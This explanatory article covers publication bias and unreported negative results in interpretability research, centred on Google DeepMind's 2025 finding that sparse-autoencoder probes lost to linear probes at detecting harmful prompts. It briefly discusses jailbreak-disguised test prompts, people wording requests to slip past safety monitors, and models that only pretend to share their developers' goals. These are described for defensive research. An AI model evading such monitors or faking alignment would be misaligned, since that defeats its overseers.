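# Publication bias and negative results in interpretability research

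## What are publication bias and negative results in interpretability research?

Publication bias exists when a study's chance of being published depends on its results. The missing studies mostly have negative results, meaning that a treatment or method did not work as hoped. Readers who see the successes without the failures overrate the method. Researchers in medicine and psychology have debated this problem for decades. Interpretability research, the part of machine learning that studies what happens inside neural networks, is much younger and has an additional reason for concern. Researchers use its tools to make claims about things nobody can inspect directly, so users have little besides a tool's track record to help them decide whether to trust it.

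### What an interpretability method claims to do

A language model turns text into numbers. At each of its layers, every word or word fragment (a "token") has a list of several thousand numbers, called the model's activations. Training produces them, and no programmer decides what any of them stands for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for understanding such a system, which is that knowing its inner mechanisms should let people predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal with it.

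Suppose researchers want to know whether a model registers that a request is harmful, meaning that its activations differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests. The model's answer is a poor guide, because a model may refuse an innocent question that contains an alarming word or comply with a dangerous one that the user has disguised. Developers already want methods that detect harmfulness from activations, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes detectors of this sort that flag harmful content while a model is still producing its answer.

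Researchers can look for a concept such as "harmful request" in a model's activations in two broad ways. They can start with the concept and search the activations for a trace of it, as a linear probe does. Or they can break the activations into parts without choosing a concept first, as sparse autoencoders do, and then check whether one of the parts corresponds to harmfulness.

### How a linear probe works

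A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained one on 450 labeled prompts, 250 safe and 200 unsafe. The prompts were written so that the same frightening words appear in both groups, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" For each prompt, Tsatsos recorded the activations after one layer and averaged them over the last eight tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers, x.

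Training then finds one weight for each of those numbers (the list w) and a single offset b, such that the score

w·x + b

comes out high for unsafe prompts and low for safe ones. The dot means: multiply each activation by its weight and add everything up. To get a probability, one passes the score s through the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1; *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) uses this form to predict, before a model has produced a single word, whether a prompt will draw out a harmful response. The weights pick out one direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the probe responds only to movement along it.

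Probes need only a few hundred labelled examples and almost no computing power. A successful probe shows that information about harmfulness is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, probes pick up correlations rather than causes.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Training a probe requires knowing what to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) appeal to researchers partly because they don't require this. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the strength of SAEs is finding unknown concepts, even if they do worse at acting on known ones.

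Looking at individual neurons, the single numbers in the list, mostly fails because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap, provided that only a few concepts are active at any moment. An SAE is a second, small neural network with two layers that researchers train on the activations of the first to try to undo the overlap.

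The encoder takes the activations x and computes a much longer list of numbers, f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), where W₁ and b₁ are learned weights and offsets and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of f is called a latent, and there may be 16,000 or a million of them for a model with only a few thousand activations per layer. The decoder then reconstructs the activations approximately as x̂ = W₂f + b₂. Each column of W₂ is one latent's direction in activation space, so x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus b₂.

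In the classic design, training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty. It charges for every bit of latent activity, so that most latents stay at zero most of the time, and the number λ sets how heavy the charge is. (Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the few strongest latents.)

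Nothing in this loss refers to concepts. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one thing a human can recognise, and they check afterwards by reading the texts on which it fires. For the running example, they would search for a latent that fires on harmful requests. If no single latent works, they can build a sparse probe from several. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) computes each latent's average activation on the positive examples and on the negative ones, keeps the k latents with the largest gap (k was 16 or 128 in most of the tests), and fits an ordinary linear classifier to those alone.

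If the search finds no harmfulness latent, the reason is hard to determine, because there is no list of the model's actual concepts to compare with the SAE's dictionary. Nobody wrote the concepts into the model, and the only way to find them is with tools like the one being tested. In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubted that a single set of "true" concepts exists at all. A missing latent could mean that the model doesn't treat harmfulness as one concept, that the dictionary is too small, or that the SAE had the wrong training data. On the last possibility, Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and others in which SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had them.

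### How researchers score these tools

Because a language model's true features are unknown, much SAE research has relied on proxy metrics such as reconstruction error and sparsity, which are easy to compute and used in place of usefulness. Both can mislead. For example, a latent for words beginning with "e" may not activate on "elephant" because a separate elephant latent already covers that word. This makes the code sparser, but the first latent's label is then wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features while still accounting for around 71% of the variation in the data. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, but the experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't prove an SAE has found the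 right concepts.

The alternative is a downstream task, which Smith and colleagues define as one that people can describe without mentioning interpretability. Detecting harmful requests meets this definition, but reconstructing layer 20 with few active latents does not.

The usual score for detection tasks is AUROC (or AUC), the chance that the classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful–harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, not on where an operator sets the alarm threshold, so the false alarm rate is worth checking too. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of benign prompts that sound harmful.

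Those prompts came from a different source than the training data, so this is an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. Such tests matter because a classifier can do well on familiar data by relying on an incidental feature, such as a typical phrasing, and then fail when that feature is missing. For a safety monitor, performance on unfamiliar data matters most, because people who want to get a harmful request past it will look for wordings its builders never tried.

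A score also needs a baseline, the simpler or established method that the new one has to beat. Tsatsos's baseline was a classifier that used only the text of the prompt. The probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on the carefully matched prompts, and by 0.03 to 0.20 on the independent set, depending on the model. Without that comparison, readers might credit the probe with detecting a model's grasp of harm when spotting words is enough for much of the task.

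Researchers can easily choose a weak baseline without meaning to. In *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, Boulesteix and Eugster (2012) explain that researchers look for a bug when their own method scores badly but tend to accept a bad score from a rival method. They note that hundreds of papers over twelve years had proposed new ways to classify gene-activity data, almost all claiming to do better than existing methods, and they take this as a sign that something was wrong with the comparisons.

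### Four kinds of negative result

With these terms in place, one can say more exactly what it means for a tool to fail.

In the plainest failures, an intervention has no effect. For example, a team finds a latent that seems to represent harmful requests and increases its activation while the model runs (called steering), but the model's answers don't change. An interpretability tool can also fail by producing output that looks just as convincing on a network with random weights, where there is nothing to find.

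Losing to a baseline is different because the tool may still work well. A sparse probe that detects harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.90 has learned something real, but if a plain linear probe gets 0.95, there is no reason to use the sparse probe for that job. In machine learning, this counts as a failure almost by definition. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter et al., 2024) takes the field's usual null hypothesis to be that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing ones. It calls a result negative when the evidence cannot reject that hypothesis, so a tie is also negative.

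In a failed replication, a second team repeats a published experiment and does not get the published result. Researchers also abandon projects without a clear answer, for example because the probe was unstable, the labels turned out to be bad, or the student moved on. Borji (2017), in *Negative Results in Computer Vision*, calls unfinished or unreliable work "no result" and would not count these projects as negative results. This distinction is fair, since an abandoned project is not evidence that the tool fails. Abandoned projects still belong on the list because an outsider sees only that nothing was published and can't tell them apart from unpublished negative results.

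Some of these failures are much more likely than others to become public. Karl and colleagues separate failures of a new method from failures of an existing, well-regarded one, and think the second kind arguably gets published more often. A loss to a baseline or a failed replication is therefore more likely to be published when the tool is already well known, since readers have a reason to care. However, Borji observes that few researchers attempt replications, because reviewers may find a success boring and a failure may be blamed on the researchers' own mistakes. When a new tool has no effect, often only its inventors know, and abandoned projects usually leave no public record. Boulesteix and Eugster found some failures in the middle of articles about something else, and others implicit in "standard" parameter settings that became standard because the alternatives did worse. Smith and colleagues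 released their findings informally because they judged them a poor fit for a paper.

### Publication bias and the file drawer

Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, gives the standard definition of publication bias, which exists if the probability that a study reaches the literature depends on its results. He counts fourteen steps, from finishing the experiment and writing it up to a later reader finding the paper and using its data. Journals and reviewers control only a few of these steps, but people make decisions at every one, so the result can influence any of them.

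Sterling (1959), in *Publication Decisions and their Possible Effects on Inferences*, warned that if failures stay unknown, other investigators may repeat the same study until one of them gets a positive result by chance and publishes it. Rosenthal (1979), in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*, gave the problem its lasting image of journals filled with the 5% of studies that are false alarms, while the other 95% sit in file drawers back at the lab. The file drawer consists of all finished or abandoned studies that nobody made public.

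Boulesteix and Eugster apply this to methods research with a story about ten teams that have the same promising idea, which does not work. Eight get disappointing results and move on. The ninth sees an improvement by luck. The tenth keeps adjusting the method to its data until the method looks better than the competition. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen, but the last two teams publish, and anyone who searches the literature finds two independent groups who agree that the idea works. They call the story a caricature and add that real examples are hard to give because the evidence for them is unpublished.

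The tenth team's conduct is close to a separate problem, selective reporting, which occurs within published papers. Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2013) distinguish the two in *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, a review of clinical research, where both are well documented. A team that tests a harmfulness probe on ten datasets, fails on all of them and publishes nothing adds to publication bias. If the team succeeds on four and writes a paper about only those four, that is selective reporting. The distinction matters to anyone looking for missing evidence, because with selective reporting there is at least a paper to examine and a team to ask about the other six datasets.

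Medical researchers can detect both problems by comparing publications with the study plans that ethics committees approved in advance. Machine learning has no equivalent record because, as Karl and colleagues note, preregistration has not caught on there. The evidence for interpretability is therefore indirect. When Kantamneni and colleagues surveyed the SAE literature in 2025, they found "surprisingly few negative results" on downstream tasks and could name only two. The count alone doesn't show whether many negative results went unpublished or whether researchers mostly used proxy metrics and rarely ran tests that could have produced negative results.

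## Why do failed interpretability projects go unreported?

Distinguishing these two explanations would require a list of every interpretability project that researchers started, including those they dropped, and no such list seems to exist. The next best method is to follow a project from the experiment to the public record and see who could stop it. The researchers may never write it up. If they do, a conference may reject the paper, or their employer may not let them release it. Some results do become public, but only in a forum comment or a figure deep inside a paper about something else, where few people will notice them.

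### What happened to 221 survey experiments

The social sciences do have a complete list of studies for at least one programme. TESS (Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences) runs survey experiments for researchers on representative samples of American adults. Reviewers judge each proposal before any data are collected, and TESS keeps an archive of all the studies it has run. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) took the experiments from 2002 to 2012, searched for the resulting papers, and emailed the researchers behind over 100 studies for which they found none. They were able to determine the results of 221 studies and what became of them. They called a result "strong" if the tests supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, "null" if all or most were unsupported, and "mixed" otherwise.

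| Result | Never written up | Written up but unpublished | Published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 31 | 7 | 10 | 48 |
| Mixed | 10 | 32 | 40 | 82 |
| Strong | 4 | 31 | 56 | 91 |

Researchers published 62% of the strong results and 21% of the null ones, a gap of about 40 percentage points. They wrote up 96% of the strong results but only 35% of the null ones, a larger gap of about 60 points.

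Once a paper was written, its result had little effect on whether it was published. Journals published 10 of the 17 null papers (59%) and 56 of the 87 strong ones (64%), and Franco and colleagues found no significant relationship between result and publication at this stage. Their table implies that if journals had accepted null papers at the same rate as strong ones, only one more would have been published. If researchers had written up null results as often as strong ones, and journals had accepted the extra papers at the same 59%, there would have been about 27 published null results instead of 10.

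This doesn't fully rule out bias by journals. Seventeen papers is a small sample, and the authors presumably wrote up the null results they thought had the best chance, so editors might have been harsher on the rest. Authors were also guessing what editors wanted. Of 26 researchers who explained by email why they had not written up a null result, 15 believed that null results had no publication potential, even when they found the result interesting themselves. Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two had gone on to publish papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. In *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019) describe a similar problem in machine learning. They think authors are reluctant to report negative results and venues are reluctant to accept them, and that it is hard to say how much each contributes.

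The TESS percentages don't carry over to interpretability, which has different habits and outlets, but the incentive to drop a failed project may well be stronger there. Franco and colleagues expected the bias to be at least as strong elsewhere, because TESS data take a lot of time and effort to obtain and researchers who have put in that work want something to show for it. Probing experiments take much less work, so a researcher loses little by dropping one.

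There appears to be no survey of how many failures interpretability researchers have left unpublished, or why. The evidence on their reasons consists of arguments, a few first-hand remarks and some individual cases.

### Why it is hard to say what failed

TESS required its studies to have enough participants to detect an effect, so a null result there had a fairly clear meaning. A null result in interpretability is much harder to interpret. Without a list of the model's true concepts, a student whose sparse probe does badly at detecting harmful requests can't easily tell whether the problem is in the SAE or the model. The code might also have a bug, or splitting up the activations might not help with this task, and the student might still not know the cause after another month of work.

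Even experienced researchers disagree about what a negative result means. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that SAEs had lost to linear probes at detecting harmful intent, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, debated the result with a member of the team. The team member thought the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent wasn't a real concept for the model or because the SAEs were bad. Marks disagreed with both explanations. He expected that sparse probes might generalise no better than ordinary ones even if an SAE had decomposed the activations perfectly, so he saw the failure as evidence more of the limits of interpretability in that setting than of a problem with SAEs. Neither disputed the numbers. A student with a similar result and less standing would have to pick one of these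 conclusions and defend it to reviewers.

Published positive results can be just as hard to settle. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but the methods of the first two had made their results impossible to compare directly.

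Lan and colleagues also explain how much small choices of method can affect results. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, copies some of the activations from the normal run into the corrupted run, and measures how much of the normal behaviour comes back. Measuring this in probabilities rather than in the model's raw scores can reverse the ranking of which components matter. A researcher who finds no effect therefore has a good reason to try the other measure, and then a different way of corrupting the prompt. If one combination works, the researcher puts it in the paper, and the earlier attempts look like debugging, which few people report.

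Gencoglu and colleagues call the extreme version of this "grad student descent", in which students change a system by trial and error until the score improves, and someone then makes up an explanation. They also note that a negative result may come from a poor implementation, and that the method could still become influential once somebody implements it properly. This gives a conscientious author a good reason not to report a failure, since announcing that a tool doesn't work when the real problem was a bug would be unfair to the tool's inventors and embarrassing for the author.

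### Good examples and lost comparisons

A successful steering experiment is easy to publicise. In *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 forum post, researchers in a mentoring programme gave a language model the opening "I decided to search my couch cushions". Pushing the model's activations towards pleasantness led the narrator to find a $20 bill, while pushing them the other way led to crumpled receipts and a lost earring. Readers can see the point of this in a few seconds. A chart in which the same technique comes fourth out of seven takes longer to appreciate and gives them less to repeat to colleagues.

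The group knew that a few hand-picked examples could mislead it, so it scored all its methods on hundreds or thousands. Lan and colleagues list cherry-picking among the field's known pitfalls and recommend testing on random or complete data and reporting negative cases. An author who follows this advice usually writes a more modest paper.

Failed projects may go unreported partly because reviewers reject null results, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in machine learning. Gencoglu and colleagues write that null results in the field are quite difficult to publish because people assume that any positive result is worth more than any negative one. They add that funding works similarly, since a proposal that builds on encouraging earlier results is more likely to get a good review. Their account is plausible and comes from inside the field, but they don't give acceptance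 rates for positive and negative papers. In medicine, where researchers have followed conference abstracts and registered studies through to publication, Franco and colleagues found that the evidence consistently pointed to little or no editorial bias. The bias could be worse in machine learning, since reviewers commonly expect a new method to beat its baselines.

Even authors who have a positive paper may leave out their negative results because they fear devaluing the work, as Gencoglu and colleagues put it. They may instead include those results somewhere inconspicuous.

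### The comparison that became Figure 12

The couch-cushion experiment was part of a larger comparison. The group belonged to the summer 2023 cohort of SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. They wanted to know which method best finds the direction in a model's activations that represents a concept. They tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat with the concept of utility, or roughly how pleasant a described situation is. They compared seven directions. One was the weight vector of a linear probe. Another, "class means", was the average activation for more pleasant sentences minus the average for less pleasant ones. A third, which needed no training data, was the activations for "Love" minus those for "Hate". Random directions served as the control.

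The probe was the best at telling the more pleasant sentence from the less pleasant one, with about 83% accuracy. "Love" minus "Hate" got about 78%, and even random directions got around 60%. But the probe was significantly worse than the other methods at steering in the model's later layers.

The probe did worst in a removal test. The researchers deleted each direction from the activations and trained a new classifier on what was left. If the direction had captured the concept, the new classifier should have been able only to guess. Deleting the class-means direction removed most of the information, but after they deleted the probe's direction, the new classifier did as well as if they had deleted nothing. The researchers suspected that the probe had picked up spurious correlations, which help with classification but have little to do with what the model goes on to write.

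A probe can be the best available detector of a concept and still be a poor guide to how the model represents it, which is a useful negative result about a very popular tool. The group posted its findings and code online. One of the researchers later recalled, in the discussion that Marks had joined, that the results appeared in the research literature only as Figure 12 of *Representation Engineering* (2023). In hindsight, the researcher thought a separate paper might have helped.

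*Representation Engineering* openly reports evidence on the weaknesses of linear probes, but does so in its twelfth figure. The abstract mentions that the paper provides baselines and calls its techniques "simple yet effective", which is the message most readers will have taken away. A person searching titles and abstracts for evidence of those weaknesses would have had no reason to open the paper.

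Readers wanted to know how the Representation Engineering paper's method compared with linear probes. *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering* argues that the paper doesn't show its method adding much to probes, which were already extremely well known, though the critic still considers the framing and the method useful contributions. He first made this argument in a comment on someone else's newsletter, then reposted it because he thought a wider audience might be interested. Both this argument about how hard probes are to beat and the one about what they can't do were therefore easy to miss.

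Researchers can also overstate negative results when they mention them informally, which can mislead readers who haven't seen the original experiment. The researcher later commented that directions from a linear probe can't be used for steering or removal. The original experiment supports this for removal, but on steering it showed only weaker performance in the later layers, for one concept in one model.

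Lan and colleagues think that a lot of this knowledge is scattered across blog posts, social media threads, chat servers and private messages. It mainly reaches people who already follow or write to the right researchers, and some of it could disappear if a server shuts down. They propose a public platform for results that don't fit into a paper.

### Below the bar for a paper

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried a simpler remedy in April 2024 by posting its first progress update, a collection of short write-ups that "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper". Some described promising early work, and others were replications or negative results.

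Several of them checked suggestions from the interpretability team at Anthropic, another AI company, which had been posting monthly updates of its own. When SAEs are trained, some latents never activate and so are wasted. Anthropic's team had proposed a fix called ghost grads. DeepMind's team replicated it and found that it did worse than the existing fix, resampling, which restarts the dead latents. A modified version did as well as resampling, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch. The team also tried several of Anthropic's other training suggestions and adopted one, a setting that sometimes helped and otherwise made no difference.

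The team had also hoped to get around the lack of ground truth by training SAEs on small artificial networks. It ran into a series of difficulties with one type of network, and another was too simple for the team to learn much about language models from it.

None of this would have made a paper, but it could save other teams from repeating the work. The researchers could publish it as an update because they didn't have to vouch for it. They asked readers to treat it like an idea from a colleague at a lab meeting and expected to be wrong about some of it. That caution was sensible, since Google's Gemini model produced an interpretation for a latent that the researchers had at first considered uninterpretable.

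Even so, the collection shows how a candid team can still produce a literature skewed toward positive results. The team hoped to turn some of the more promising pieces into rigorous papers later. A small positive finding could therefore become a formal paper, while a failed replication of ghost grads would most likely remain only in the collection.

### When the employer decides

Scientists at a company may need permission to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy intended to protect the company's lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a news item on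 Investing.com, adds that the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals. Researchers also said that the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work highlighting weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to the summary of the report in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

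The last claim does describe a company suppressing unflattering results. But these accounts are about commercially sensitive research in general, and none mentions interpretability. The month before, DeepMind's interpretability team had published disappointing results from its own extensive work on SAEs. A finding that SAEs make poor detectors is of little use to competitors and doesn't reflect badly on Gemini. If the policy affects interpretability at all, it is more likely to hold back a study that used interpretability tools to expose a flaw in Gemini, though there is no public evidence of such a case.

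### Keeping research private for safety

Some researchers have argued for withholding interpretability work because it might speed up AI development. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan set out the case in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). Understanding a system better usually makes it easier to improve, and two papers on making AI more capable had already been motivated by Anthropic's interpretability work. But Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable. They recommended deciding case by case, with low-risk work published widely and work with a high potential for advancing AI shown first to a small trusted circle.

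Their opponents found this too cautious. One commenter pointed out that very few people work on interpretability and very many work on making AI more powerful, so sharing interpretability research helps the smaller group much more. Others wanted more secrecy. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, would have liked a large interpretability community whose members shared everything with each other and nothing with outsiders.

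On its face, this argument shouldn't produce the usual publication bias. A tool that doesn't work is unlikely to help anyone build a stronger AI, so most failures are safe to publish by Hobbhahn and Chan's criteria. If researchers followed the advice perfectly, they would withhold mainly successes, and the literature would make interpretability look worse than it is.

The advice can also hide failures. If a method circulates only in private, outsiders can't test it, and insiders can't easily publish that it failed. Worry about publishing may also affect people whose work is unlikely to be dangerous. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who contributed his opinion to the post, often saw newcomers without a mentor become very stressed about whether their work was dangerous. He considered this unproductive, since an unmentored first project is unlikely to yield good research, let alone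 an accidental breakthrough. Such projects probably fail more often than most, so any work these newcomers withhold will include many negative results. No one knows how much work has been withheld for safety reasons.

### Reasons to publish a failure anyway

Interpretability also has advantages that TESS researchers lacked. Lan and colleagues note that the research takes fewer resources than work in many other fields, and that much of the discussion happens on open forums and chat servers. Researchers abandon failed projects sooner when the work takes few resources, but outsiders can also check reported successes more easily. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a forum post, re-examined a well-known method for finding a "truth" direction in a model's activations. The method beat random directions, though not by a huge margin, since random ones averaged 75% accuracy on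 some easy datasets. The author could publish this without persuading a reviewer that it was new or important enough.

Researchers can also earn credit for reporting failures openly. LessWrong, the forum where DeepMind's team posted its 2025 report, promoted the report to its readers and praised it for sharing negative results and explaining, without overstatement, how they had changed the team's research plans. In the same report, the team shared an idea for improving SAEs that it had only partly tested. One member wrote that the team would have tested the idea further if it had been continuing with SAEs, but that releasing it seemed better than not releasing it.

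However, this was a well-known team giving up on a well-known tool, so readers would have been interested in almost anything it had to say. A student whose own new method has failed can post on the same forum for free, but the rewards are smaller. Hobbhahn and Chan observe that academics usually don't count a blog post as research, no matter how good it is. Writing up the failure also leaves a student who needs publications to get the next job with less time for a project that might still work.

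## What did Google DeepMind report about sparse autoencoders in 2025?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025 it announced that it was deprioritising fundamental research on them, in the forum post *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The main experiment compared sparse probes with ordinary linear probes on a test that the team had expected to favour the sparse ones, but the linear probes performed better. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also described their attempts to get better results from the SAEs and their doubts about what the result meant, so readers can judge how much the conclusion depends on this one experiment.

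### Why the team wanted a practical test

The Google DeepMind team had put a lot of work into SAEs without knowing how well they worked. It saw far more structure in the latents than chance would produce. But when someone typed an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, the active latents didn't quite fit any clear explanation. Without a list of the model's true concepts, the team couldn't determine how well SAEs worked by looking at more latents.

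Smith and colleagues had already concluded that current SAEs were far from recovering a model's true set of concepts, if it has one. They still hoped that an imperfect understanding of a model might be enough to explain a mysterious failure, or to tell whether the model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with such problems, they should already make it possible to do something that other methods can't easily do. The team therefore looked for a downstream task on which to compare SAEs with well-implemented baselines. They hoped to beat the baseline, but would also have been encouraged if the SAE had come a close second by solving the task in a different way.

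Marks, the main critic of the team's conclusions, thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already. One can object that some good tools take years to become useful, but Marks didn't make this objection.

The team chose to detect harmful intent in prompts because success is measurable, other people care about the task, and SAEs seemed likely to have an edge. They didn't expect that edge on familiar data, where linear probes have the advantage because they train on labelled examples, but they hoped that SAEs would do better on out-of-distribution data.

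The argument for this depends on a distinction between three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn from its training examples. Some patterns are noise, quirks of those particular examples that a probe learns to ignore with enough data. Others are spurious correlations, which hold throughout one dataset, including its test set, but fail on data from elsewhere. The rest are true signal, which holds in every dataset.

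A dense probe, which uses all the activations, can add up many faint spurious correlations. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the SAE would have latents for them. A probe limited to a handful of latents would then rely on those and have little capacity to fit anything else.

### How the experiment worked

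The team used Gemma 2 9B IT, an openly released Google chat model, and read its activations at layer 20, where probes performed most reliably. They labeled each request only by what the user was asking for, so a harmful request counted as harmful even if it came with a jailbreak (wording that gets a model to drop its safeguards) and the model complied.

| | Training and validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
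| Number of prompts | 4,046 training, 1,014 validation | 3,850 |
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), a benchmark of harmless prompts that models often refuse, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreak disguises | four | two different ones |
| Harmless rewrites | two | two different ones |

The harmless rewrites kept a prompt's alarming text but asked for something innocent, such as how many words it contained. The test included these rewrites as well as harmful prompts disguised to look innocent, so a probe couldn't do well just by detecting alarming words. When the team had disguises of different strengths, it put the weaker ones in the training data to make the out-of-distribution (OOD) test harder.

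The team built sparse probes from single latents and then from sets of 2 to 50. It selected the latents either by the gap in average activation or with a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and the two methods gave similar results. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations to find out whether the SAE was losing information about harm.

The first results were disappointing, and the team wondered whether the test had been fair. It had trained its existing SAEs, released in 2024 as Gemma Scope, on the chat model's activations, but the text was general training data formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's responses. The team therefore trained new SAEs from scratch on real chat data and separately fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both approaches helped by about the same amount. Resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning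 made no significant difference, nor did adding the experiment's harmful prompts to the SAEs' training data.

The team put all this effort into the SAEs, which still performed worse, so a weak baseline can't explain the result. If anything, the team gave the SAEs extra chances.

### What the probes scored

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data. On the OOD test its AUROC was about 0.999, which means it ranked a harmful prompt below a harmless one in roughly one pair out of a thousand, even with disguises that were not in its training data. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well it did, regardless of how it compared with SAEs.

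The post's summary reports that single latents did much worse and couldn't even fit the training set. The detailed results are a little less negative, since the best latent from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the linear probe in some cases. The post gives the linear probe's scores in a table but shows the sparse probes' scores only in charts, so its text doesn't give the size of either gap.

The account of how many latents a sparse probe needs is similarly loose. According to the summary, sparse probes could fit the training set with about 20 latents. In the detailed results, the gap between sparse and linear probes had largely closed at five or more latents, though a small gap generally remained. Both could be true if five latents come near the linear probe's performance and matching it on the training data takes about 20, but neither passage gives this explanation.

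Whichever number is right, sparse probes with enough latents were nearly perfect on familiar data and distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution test, while the dense probe did almost as well on both. The team had predicted the opposite. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions help explain why. The table shows how much worse they performed than probes trained on the real activations.

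| | Training | In-distribution test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A probe on the SAE's reconstruction can use every active latent at once, so a drop in its performance can't come from being restricted to a few latents. On familiar prompts it did almost as well as a probe on the real activations, but on the out-of-distribution test it scored 0.048 lower with the original SAE. If the difference is in AUROC, the score fell from 0.999 to about 0.95, and wrongly ordered pairs rose from one in a thousand to about one in twenty.

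Smith and colleagues took this as evidence that SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent. But the reconstructions may have kept that information, and the probe may have learned a direction that transferred less well. Training a probe directly on reconstructions of the out-of-distribution prompts would help distinguish the two explanations.

The linear probe's near-perfect score of 0.999 may depend heavily on this particular dataset. Two new disguises and two new rewrites are a small sample of what users might try, and AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a working monitor would raise. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which tests probes on requests to misuse AI for cyberattacks, finds that they complement other classifiers effectively, but that robustness to distribution shifts "remains a difficult problem for probes". Linear probes therefore shouldn't be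 expected to do this well everywhere, though this doesn't excuse the SAEs' weaker results on the same test.

### How the latents exposed a flaw in the data

SAEs did help the team find flaws in its datasets, which it hadn't set out to test. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The team then found that only the harmless dataset contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. It removed this and other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, before running the final comparison.

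A linear probe trained on the uncleaned data would presumably have learned to treat question marks as a sign that a prompt was harmless, and then done worse on the OOD test. The linear probe's reported score is therefore partly due to the SAE, and Smith and colleagues say that this slightly biases the comparison against SAEs. But the cleaning also helped the sparse probes, because the question-mark latent was among the best at separating the two datasets and a sparse probe would likely have selected it. The published results don't show how the comparison would have come out on the uncleaned data.

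The episode also shows a flaw in the original argument for sparse probes. A spurious correlation can have a very clear latent of its own, so a probe with only a few latents can still rely on it. The team had hoped that using so few latents would leave no room for spurious correlations.

This use may not require an SAE. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand. However, Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results by looking at the texts on which a linear probe responds most strongly, and Smith and colleagues expected that this would have worked for them too. An SAE is still convenient because the flaw is in the data, so researchers can find it with an SAE for a small model before training anything on a larger one. Other researchers have since developed the use of SAEs to study data.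 For example, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents them as a toolkit for data analysis.

### What the team concluded

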